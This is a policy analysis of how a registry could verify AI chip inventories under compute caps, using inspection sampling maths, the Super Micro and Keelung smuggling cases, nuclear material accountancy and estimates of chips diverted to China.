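n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of chips the owner has declared, d is the number that are missing, and n is the number inspectors check. β is the risk the regulator will accept that inspectors find nothing wrong.

If inspectors pick n chips at random, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d of them are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula, which slightly overstates the number of chips to check. The IAEA plans checks on nuclear material in the same way.

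Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, β is 0.05. Since 0.05^(1/500) is about 0.994, the formula gives a sample of 60 chips, less than 1 percent of the inventory.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP makes inspection harder, because 325 missing H100s are enough to exceed it in 90 days, and 80 are enough in a year. The table uses the same 95 percent chance of detection.

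| Chips declared | Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 325 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 368 |
| 100,000 | 325 | 918 |
| 1,000,000 | 325 | 9,176 |

The cap determines how many missing chips are dangerous, however large the inventory is, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the inventory. To detect 325 missing chips, inspectors have to check about 0.9 percent of the chips the owner declares. The inspection programme that Fist and Grunewald costed in 2023 could check 30,000 chips a year. If those checks were spread at random over the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, they would reliably reveal a gap only if at least about 2,000 chips were missing. That many H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

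Inspectors also have to spread their checks across many servers, because thieves and smugglers usually take whole machines, each with eight chips. If 5 percent of the servers listed at a site are missing, inspectors who pick eight at random and check all 64 chips in them have only a 34 percent chance of noticing. They would need to look for about 60 servers to have a 95 percent chance.

A single gap doesn't prove that anyone has diverted chips. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year and owners have a month to report replacements, a site with 10,000 chips will have about 40 outdated entries at any time. A sample of 92 would include at least one of them in roughly a third of inspections. The regulator therefore needs a rule for how to respond to a gap, such as taking a larger sample the same day and checking the repair records.

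The 95 percent figure also holds only if inspectors choose the sample at random and report honestly, and if each identity number stays with its chip. If the owner steers inspectors towards full shelves, a larger sample may not help. If fakes fill the gaps and inspectors recognise only one in ten, they need about 600 checks in the first example instead of 60, and if they never recognise a fake, no number of checks is enough.

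### The Super Micro case

All three conditions failed in the largest chip-smuggling case so far, if the charges are accurate. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside contractor whom they call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025. At the price per server in the Earthmade order, $510 million would buy around 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in two days.

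The indictment does not name the buyer. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) used unnamed sources to identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when the article appeared in May.

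Super Micro's compliance staff had suspicions. Sales to the buyer rose to nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024, and that October the staff audited the buyer and paused shipments. They briefly paused them again in April 2025. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

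In August 2025, the compliance team visited the servers and recorded 2,107 of them, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. If each real server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the missing servers could have performed 10^24 FLOP in about 42 hours.

The auditors had counted objects with the right shape and labels. They had little chance of drawing a useful random sample, because Chang and the buyer's executives allegedly managed the auditors' access to the site. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and the buyer allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment away from the warehouse.

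Four months later, some of the same replicas were set out for a Commerce Department inspector. Prosecutors say Sun and a broker prepared them by moving labels and serial numbers, and that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the inspector's questions. An inspector who checked the labels against a registry could have found that every number matched.

Public accounts do not show exactly what exposed the scheme. The rapid growth in sales was an early warning, and Bloomberg reports that several days after the August audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the buyer. The request suggests that officials doubted the buyer before the December inspection. Surveillance footage of the preparations for that visit gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence.

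Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

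The scheme began around October 2023, so it had run for almost two years before BIS stopped the shipments.

### The Keelung case

A smaller case in Taiwan involves checks that prosecutors say never took place. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers from Super Micro's Taiwan branch. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

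The two companies had strict rules for such sales. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies had to inspect the site.

The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, said it would keep the servers at a data centre run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the site had too little electricity and network capacity for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager nevertheless told the company that the required verification was complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

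*Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, the 74 contained 592 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks.

An outsider could have tested the alleged lie without seeing any chips. The 130 B300 servers would need about 2 megawatts with cooling, even if each used no more power than an H100 server. The electricity company could have told a registrar whether the site had a connection that large.

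### Insiders and sellers' data

Comparing the seller's report with the buyer's is useful only when the seller and buyer have different interests. In both cases, prosecutors say that people on the selling side were helping the buyer, so a registrar would have received matching reports of a false sale.

A third report does not always solve the problem. The Keelung defendants include a project manager at Chief Telecom, the company whose data centre was supposed to hold the servers. A registrar who asked the data centre to confirm the arrangement might have reached someone involved in it. Records from an electricity supplier, a bank or a customs agency are more useful because fewer of their employees would profit from the sale.

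The possible profits from reselling servers are large compared with a salesperson's pay. Keelung prosecutors say the head of the buying company received more than $21.2 million from reselling the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. A buyer could use part of that to bribe employees to approve a sale or delay a report.

Employers also have much to lose. Super Micro's share price fell 33 percent in the trading session after the US indictment became public (Quartz, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip* reported that the company dismissed several employees after an internal investigation and said senior management had not known of the scheme. Super Micro also said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of the two former employees there. A server maker might therefore welcome rules that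 make its staff easier to supervise.

One such rule would bar anyone who earns a commission on a sale from certifying the buyer or the site. Another would require the seller to tell the registrar whenever its compliance staff put a customer on hold, and to get the registrar's agreement before resuming shipments. In the Super Micro case, an official outside the company would then have learned of a hold in October 2024, about ten months before BIS itself asked for one.

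Officials at the agency that runs the registry could also corrupt it. An official who sold the list of planned inspections would give owners time to borrow chips or prepare replicas. The registrar could limit this by choosing sites at random shortly before each visit and recording who looked up each entry.

### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most relevant experience of overseas inspection. Its staff carry out end-use checks to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine before an export or that the goods are in the right place afterwards. In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. These figures cover all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some of the checks can have involved AI chips.

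Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the work. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, when its head asked Congress to fund 30. The number has since grown to 25, and BIS's budget request for the 2027 financial year would raise it to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

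The same request would nearly double the bureau's total budget, from $235 million to $450 million, and add 1,077 full-time positions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The enforcement branch received $87 million in 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The bureau may find it difficult to grow this quickly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024 and found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

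A registry would need many more visits than BIS now makes. By 2023 estimates of the number of data centres, 1,840 checks a year would be enough to visit every one above 10 megawatts. At the same rate, BIS would need five to 16 years to visit all those above 0.1 megawatts once, and one of the smaller ones could hold a cluster able to break a 10^24 cap.

Coverage is thinnest in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks in the 2024 financial year, or roughly one in 10,000. Many of those exports pose little risk, so BIS probably checked a higher share of sensitive shipments.

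The auditors also found that BIS had lost track of some checks. Of the 642 it selected in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its database, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the database cannot send alerts about overdue checks. They accepted the auditors' recommendations and began to correct the cases.

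More officers alone would not fix these problems. The sampling formula gives the chance that an inspector finds a gap, but finding one does little good if nobody reads the inspector's report for a year. A separate audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General in May 2026 found weaknesses in how BIS chooses high-risk shipments to check. A registry would need random checks, because the 95 percent figure applies only to a random sample, and also targeted ones, because a tip or a suspicious payment can lead inspectors straight to the right warehouse.

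### Surprise visits

The organisers of the alleged Super Micro fraud knew when the inspectors were coming. If the visits had been unannounced, they would have had to keep convincing replicas on display all the time. Nuclear inspectors already make visits at short notice. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that most countries have with the IAEA, they can ask to see certain places with 24 hours' warning, or two hours if they are already on the site.

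Visits also have to be frequent enough to catch a violator during a training run. Suppose an owner moves 325 H100s to a hidden site for 90 days and then brings them back. If inspectors come on random days, four times a year on average, the owner has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding inspection while the chips are away. With 12 visits a year, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But 12 visits a year to each of 1,000 large sites would mean 12,000 inspections, more than six times as many as BIS did in 2025 for all products.

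An owner with several sites might also move chips between them ahead of the inspectors. Teams could prevent this by visiting all the sites on the same day, though a foreign government could still delay them by issuing visas slowly.

### Tests on the machine

Inspectors could expose a non-working replica by starting the server with their own software, reading the chips' identity numbers and timing a calculation. This test relies on the chips' ordinary functions, so it needs no location device or special firmware.

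For example, the inspector could create two random tables of numbers, each with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, and have the chip multiply them. That takes 2.5 × 10^14 operations. An H100 running at 60 percent of its peak speed would finish in less than half a second, while an ordinary processor doing 5 trillion operations per second would take 50 seconds. The inspector can check the answer on a laptop, because verifying such a product takes far less computation than producing it. The server should be disconnected from the network during the test so that a chip elsewhere cannot do the work.

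A few tests would probably have been enough in August 2025. If only half of the 2,107 servers had been replicas, switching on five at random would have had a 97 percent chance of revealing at least one replica. Inspectors would have to test about 149 servers to catch a more cautious smuggler who replaced just 41, enough to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days.

Servers in storage are hard to test because a warehouse may not have the 10 kilowatts of power that each one needs. Inspectors could take selected machines to a workshop, or the owner could mail selected chips to a government office, as Fist and Grunewald proposed. A registrar should be suspicious of new accelerators that stay in boxes for months, since unused chips lose value and earn nothing.

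A test proves that a working chip of the right speed is present, but it cannot prove that the chip is the registered one if somebody has altered the identity number.

### Seals

After testing a server, an inspector could close it with a tamper-evident seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it since. On later visits, inspectors could check most of the seals by eye and test only a few machines. The seals have to be hard to copy or move. The IAEA has long used metal seals with random markings inside. Staff photograph the markings beforehand and compare them with the photographs when the seal comes back.

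Repairs would make seals less useful in data centres than in nuclear stores. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, about a third of eight-chip servers will need at least one chip replaced in a year. Technicians would have to break the seals to make these repairs, and either an inspector would have to return each time or the registrar would have to trust the owner's repair log. Seals would work better on servers in storage or in transit, which nobody has much reason to open. The seals would also have to attach the server to its rack or crate, because otherwise a thief could carry away the sealed machine without damaging the seal.

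### Separate auditors

Super Micro's auditors worked for the company making the sale, and the buyer had once been its 11th most profitable customer. The proposed Chip Security Act would also accept on-site audits to verify location, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who hires and pays the auditors. Factories there normally hired their own, who often reported that a plant met the legal limits when it did not. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors' reports were much more accurate, and the factories they audited polluted less.

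A chip registrar could copy all of this by collecting a fee from owners, assigning auditors at random, and sending a second team to repeat some inspections without telling the first. A bribed auditor would then risk being contradicted by someone the owner had not met. The weakness is that independent auditors would be scarce. Few people outside the industry know how to test AI servers, and many who do have worked for the companies they would be checking.

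### Rewards for informants

A large false inventory needs the participation of many people, including warehouse workers, drivers and brokers, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously on May 20, 2026, would encourage them to. According to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), people who give BIS original information would receive 10 to 30 percent of any resulting fines. The law would also keep their identities confidential and forbid employers to retaliate. The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives.

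An informant's reward could outweigh a smuggler's bribe. BIS fined the software company Cadence $95 million in 2025 over exports to blacklisted buyers, and an informant's share of a penalty that size would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. But rewards are paid from the fines the government collects, so someone who reported a shell company with no assets might get nothing. A registry could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for each missing chip that a tip helps to find.

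The bill would require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. That deadline is reasonable for a smuggling case, but in 60 days 325 H100s would complete two-thirds of a 90-day training run to 10^24 FLOP. A regulator enforcing a cap would need to send inspectors within days. Rewards would help least when a government runs the hidden cluster, because that government would pay no American fine and could imprison the informant.

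## How many chips the books would miss

A registrar can measure the combined effect of resale, shell companies and false inventories by comparing the number of chips ever made with the number it can still locate:

U = M − S − V

Here M is the number of chips made, S the number the registrar has confirmed as scrapped, V the number with a verified holder, and U the number unaccounted for. A holder counts as verified only if someone independent has recently confirmed that the holder has the chip.

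Suppose factories have made 20.5 million chips and recyclers have destroyed 500,000, so 20 million should still exist. If the registrar has verified the holders of 19.8 million, the remaining 200,000, or 1 percent, are unaccounted for.

Many of those 200,000 might be harmless. Some would be dead boards in storerooms or servers in transit, and others might be in military sites that inspectors cannot enter. But U can also be too low. If each replica server in the Super Micro case stood in for eight chips, a registrar who trusted the August 2025 audit would have counted nearly 17,000 missing chips in V. Working chips reported as scrap also lower U, because they make S too high.

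The same subtraction works for a single company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's early checks located the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so were unaccounted for until Nvidia said it had found them elsewhere. A regulator could not verify that without an independent count.

The registrar has to account for each chip individually. If it compared only totals, 400 chips declared by both a cloud company and its tenant would cancel out 400 that had disappeared elsewhere.

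### Chips sold before registration

A registry's first problem is the chips that already exist when it opens. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 20 million at the end of 2025.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole stock has grown as fast as quarterly sales, it will reach roughly 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Because that figure is an extrapolation, the calculations below use 20 million.

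These totals compare chips by their 8-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. A 16-bit comparison would give about the same answer for most chips sold so far, apart from Rubin.

The owners of most of these chips should be easy to identify, because the five largest held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If those five declared everything, the registrar would still have to find the owners of 5.8 million H100 equivalents. If it traced 98 percent of those chips, 116,000 H100 equivalents would remain unaccounted for, enough for three 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

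After the first declarations and inspections, Scher and Thiergart would use security cameras to check that the chips stay in their data centres. Inspectors would then not have to repeat the whole initial count, but the cameras would not cover chips whose owners never declared them.

The later a registry opens, the more existing chips it has to locate. If 50 million H100 equivalents were already in use, a registry could locate 99 percent of them and still miss 500,000. The percentage located might improve with time, because the largest companies buy many of the new chips and keep good records, but the number of missing chips matters more.

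If a maker refuses to open its books, even M is uncertain, but serial numbers could help to estimate it. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and came much closer to the true figure than conventional intelligence did. If a maker numbers its chips in sequence and an inspector sees k of them, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest serial number seen. With 99 chips seen and a highest number of 594,000, the estimate is about 600,000. A maker could defeat the method by assigning numbers at random.

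### Failures and scrap

Chips also leave the stock when they fail, and nobody knows precisely how often they do. Fist and Grunewald estimated 5 percent a year. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. It attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the fast memory attached to them.

If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. Counting only the 148 gives about 6 percent. The true loss rate is probably lower than either, since a restart or repair fixes many faults.

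Failure rates also differ between sites. In a 2024 study of two research clusters with A100s, Meta's engineers counted 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one and 2.3 in the other. These figures include all faults, even network faults, so they are a poor guide to how many chips were scrapped. But if rates can differ nearly threefold between two clusters owned by the same company, a registrar would have trouble proving that an owner who reported an unusually high rate was lying.

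In a stock of 20 million H100s, the difference between losing 5 percent and losing 6 percent a year is 200,000 chips. If the registrar accepted any plausible failure report, that many working chips could disappear every year without raising suspicion.

The registrar can avoid relying on failure rates by making owners hand dead chips to a recycler. But some chips would burn, get lost in the post or have unreadable numbers. Even if the registrar could confirm 99 percent of a million losses a year, the other 10,000 chips would be added to the unaccounted-for total each year. That is about 30 times the number of H100s needed to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days.

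### The nuclear model

Inspectors already keep balances of this kind for plutonium and enriched uranium. Under nuclear material accountancy, a plant adds what it received during a period to what it had at the start, then subtracts what it shipped and what it had left at the end. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

In a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can measure tonnes of liquid, powder and residue perfectly. Inspectors need a rule for deciding when a shortfall is too large to be a measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and inspectors raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.65σ, they will raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing.

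A real loss moves the centre of the curve by the amount lost. The alarm level is 1.65σ from where the centre sits when nothing is lost, and the centre has to move another 1.65σ past that level to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time. The loss therefore has to be about 3.3σ.

If a large plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and σ is 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms, inspectors can reliably detect only losses of about 264 kilograms or more from an annual balance. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors reduce the problem by closing the balance more often, and they also use cameras and seals.

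Innocent shortfalls can also be large. In 2003, Japan disclosed that 206 kilograms of plutonium were missing from the books of its Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation. Officials later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay, but could not explain the remaining 59 kilograms.

Chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material because an inspector can count them. The same is true of the fuel at an ordinary power reactor, where the nuclear material stays inside numbered assemblies. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. A complete chip registry would resemble the reactor more than the reprocessing plant. For each missing chip, it would give an identity number and a last known holder whom the registrar could question.

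Errors in that list would come from false or missing entries, which do not follow a bell curve. Ten thousand small measurement errors tend to cancel out, but a warehouse full of replicas adds thousands of chips to V at once, with nothing to offset them. If a registrar estimated σ from past mistakes and applied the 3.3σ rule, the result would look precise but mean very little.

The rule is still useful for judging estimates made from outside. If an estimate of the world stock had a standard deviation of 5 percent, or a million H100 equivalents, about 3.3 million would have to disappear before the shortfall could be reliably detected. Ordinary bookkeeping errors can be as large as that standard deviation. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by around a million H100 equivalents because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners.

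Even a complete registry would have a backlog of unreported failures. If 5 percent of chips failed each year and owners took a month to report each failure, the backlog would be about 83,000 chips in a stock of 20 million, and a violator's 325 chips could go unnoticed among them for a few weeks. The registrar would do better to track how long each chip had been unaccounted for than to track the total, because most of the 83,000 entries would clear within a month and stolen chips would remain missing.

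Nuclear inspectors have also had to check opening inventories. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it gave the IAEA access to old operating records, which inspectors used to work out how much enriched uranium the country had made. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and the government refused to let them visit two sites that might have resolved the discrepancy. An undeclared chip leaves no such chemical evidence. To detect a false opening declaration, a chip registrar would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches.

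### Estimates of chips diverted to China

No registrar has ever compared its records of AI chips with a physical count. The closest substitute for that comparison is estimates of how many chips have reached China in violation of US export controls.

CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Fist and Grunewald made this estimate by combining press reports with a model that multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but Fist and Grunewald considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 30 percent of the capacity China acquired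 in 2024 for running AI models.

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate appears in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which was part of an effort to count all of the country's AI hardware.

The latest full estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, puts the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world stock and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

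Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it listed alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The median of this first estimate was 530,000.

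The adjustment for undiscovered cases matters most. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of diversion is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90 percent range for this figure is 10 to 80 percent in the main text, though a note gives the upper end as 60. Each chip in a known case represents ten smuggled chips if the figure is 10 percent, and 1.25 if it is 80 percent.

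Epoch AI's second estimate used the approach CNAS had taken to the Chinese market. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000.

The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But the agreement among the three organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in the list of cases, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips were diverted.

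Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the average price per chip in Epoch AI's entry for the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since countries often record different origins for goods that pass through a third port.

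Searches of public documents have turned up far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Still, $13.4 million would buy about 430 H100s at the 2025 price, more than a violator needs to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days.

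| Source | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, cases and market | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, Malaysian trade | 2024–2025 | About $3 billion | None given |
| C4ADS, traced shipments | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | A minimum |

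### Nvidia's account

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025, Anthropic argued for tighter export controls and cited smuggling cases, including a shipment of graphics cards hidden with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales" about smuggled electronics, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). But Hong Kong customs had reported seizing 70 cards with the lobsters in 2023. Even if all 70 had been as fast as H100s, they would have needed about 14 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's reply did not address the evidence about the largest alleged schemes, which used ordinary freight and false papers.

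Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When two congressional committees questioned him on December 1, 2026, he no longer denied that smuggling had occurred and called it a complex problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority, which has been harshly critical of Huang, wrote that summary, but CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) also describes nearly 12 hours of testimony in which he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall.

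TechSpot reports that Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally, and that Nvidia could not be held responsible for whom its customers sold to.

The hearings therefore did not produce a number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers this their most important failure. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. The result would be an opening inventory for Southeast Asia, compiled years after the sales. Nvidia is probably right that it cannot track every chip its customers resell.

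### Missing chips and the cap

A registry could be very accurate and still miss enough chips to break a low cap. If the stock were 20 million H100 equivalents, a registry that missed 1 percent would miss 200,000 chips, enough for about six simultaneous 90-day runs at 10^26 FLOP. A 90-day run at 10^24 FLOP would need less than 0.002 percent of the stock.

If a violator could obtain every missing chip, the registrar would need to locate more than 99.998 percent of the stock to rule out a 90-day breach of a 10^24 cap. It would need to locate about 99.98 percent for a 10^25 cap, 99.8 percent for 10^26, and 98.4 percent for 10^27. A well-run registry might be accurate enough for the 10^27 cap, but few large inventories of any kind are accurate enough for the 10^24 cap.

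But no single violator is likely to obtain every missing chip. The next table gives the share a violator would need for a 90-day run, using Epoch AI's smuggling estimates as examples of how many chips might be missing.

| Missing H100 equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (1 percent of the stock) | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% | Not enough |
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% | Not enough |
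| 660,000 (median) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 49% |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

### How many chips one violator could gather

Reports from the Chinese market suggest that a private buyer could collect enough chips to reach the two lower caps. According to Epoch AI's review, one seller told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Two of the smaller orders would provide enough chips for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

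A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI counts the order as 2,400 chips and includes it among the successful diversions, even though its size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Another broker, known as Mike, handled 4,800 chips. That many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

Gathering enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run would be harder, though some sellers have come close. The Financial Times reported that Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million worth of restricted chips in about three months of 2025. At the average price Epoch AI uses for that period, this was about 9,600 chips, equivalent to 17,600 H100s. A customer who bought them all could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about five and a half months.

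A large company could also buy directly from a diversion scheme. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro case involved about 141,000 H100 equivalents. If one final customer had received a quarter of those, it could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in under 90 days. Nobody has published how the chips were divided among the customers, so this only illustrates the scale.

Chips from many sellers are less useful for training than the same number bought together. They may belong to different generations, and the buyer also needs fast network equipment to connect them. If these problems halved utilisation from 0.4 to 0.2, the buyer would need twice as many chips, or 65,000 H100s for a 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP. A big order also attracts attention and pushes up the price.

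The chips could be spread across several sites, though. At the lower utilisation, 13 sites with 5,000 chips each could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days, and Scher and Thiergart expect a violator to prefer a distributed run if large runs were illegal.

A government can gather chips more easily, since it can order companies to hand them over. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right and the Chinese government took control of every smuggled chip in the country, it would have enough for two 90-day runs at 10^27 FLOP, or one at half the usual utilisation. Companies now use those chips for their own business, and there is no evidence that the government plans to take them. But a regulator enforcing a treaty between states would have to assume that one violator could use all the country's unaccounted-for chips.

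### Export controls as a test of registries

These smuggling figures come from a period when no chip registry existed. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone verifying the final user and detecting diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. A registry would have made many of the known schemes harder, but would have helped less against replica servers with copied labels.

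Smuggling figures also leave out some of the chips that a registry could miss. Epoch AI's 3 percent estimate covers only chips that crossed one border illegally. An owner in Texas or a Chinese company that buys from Huawei has had no reason to hide chips, but under a worldwide cap, owners in every country might have one.

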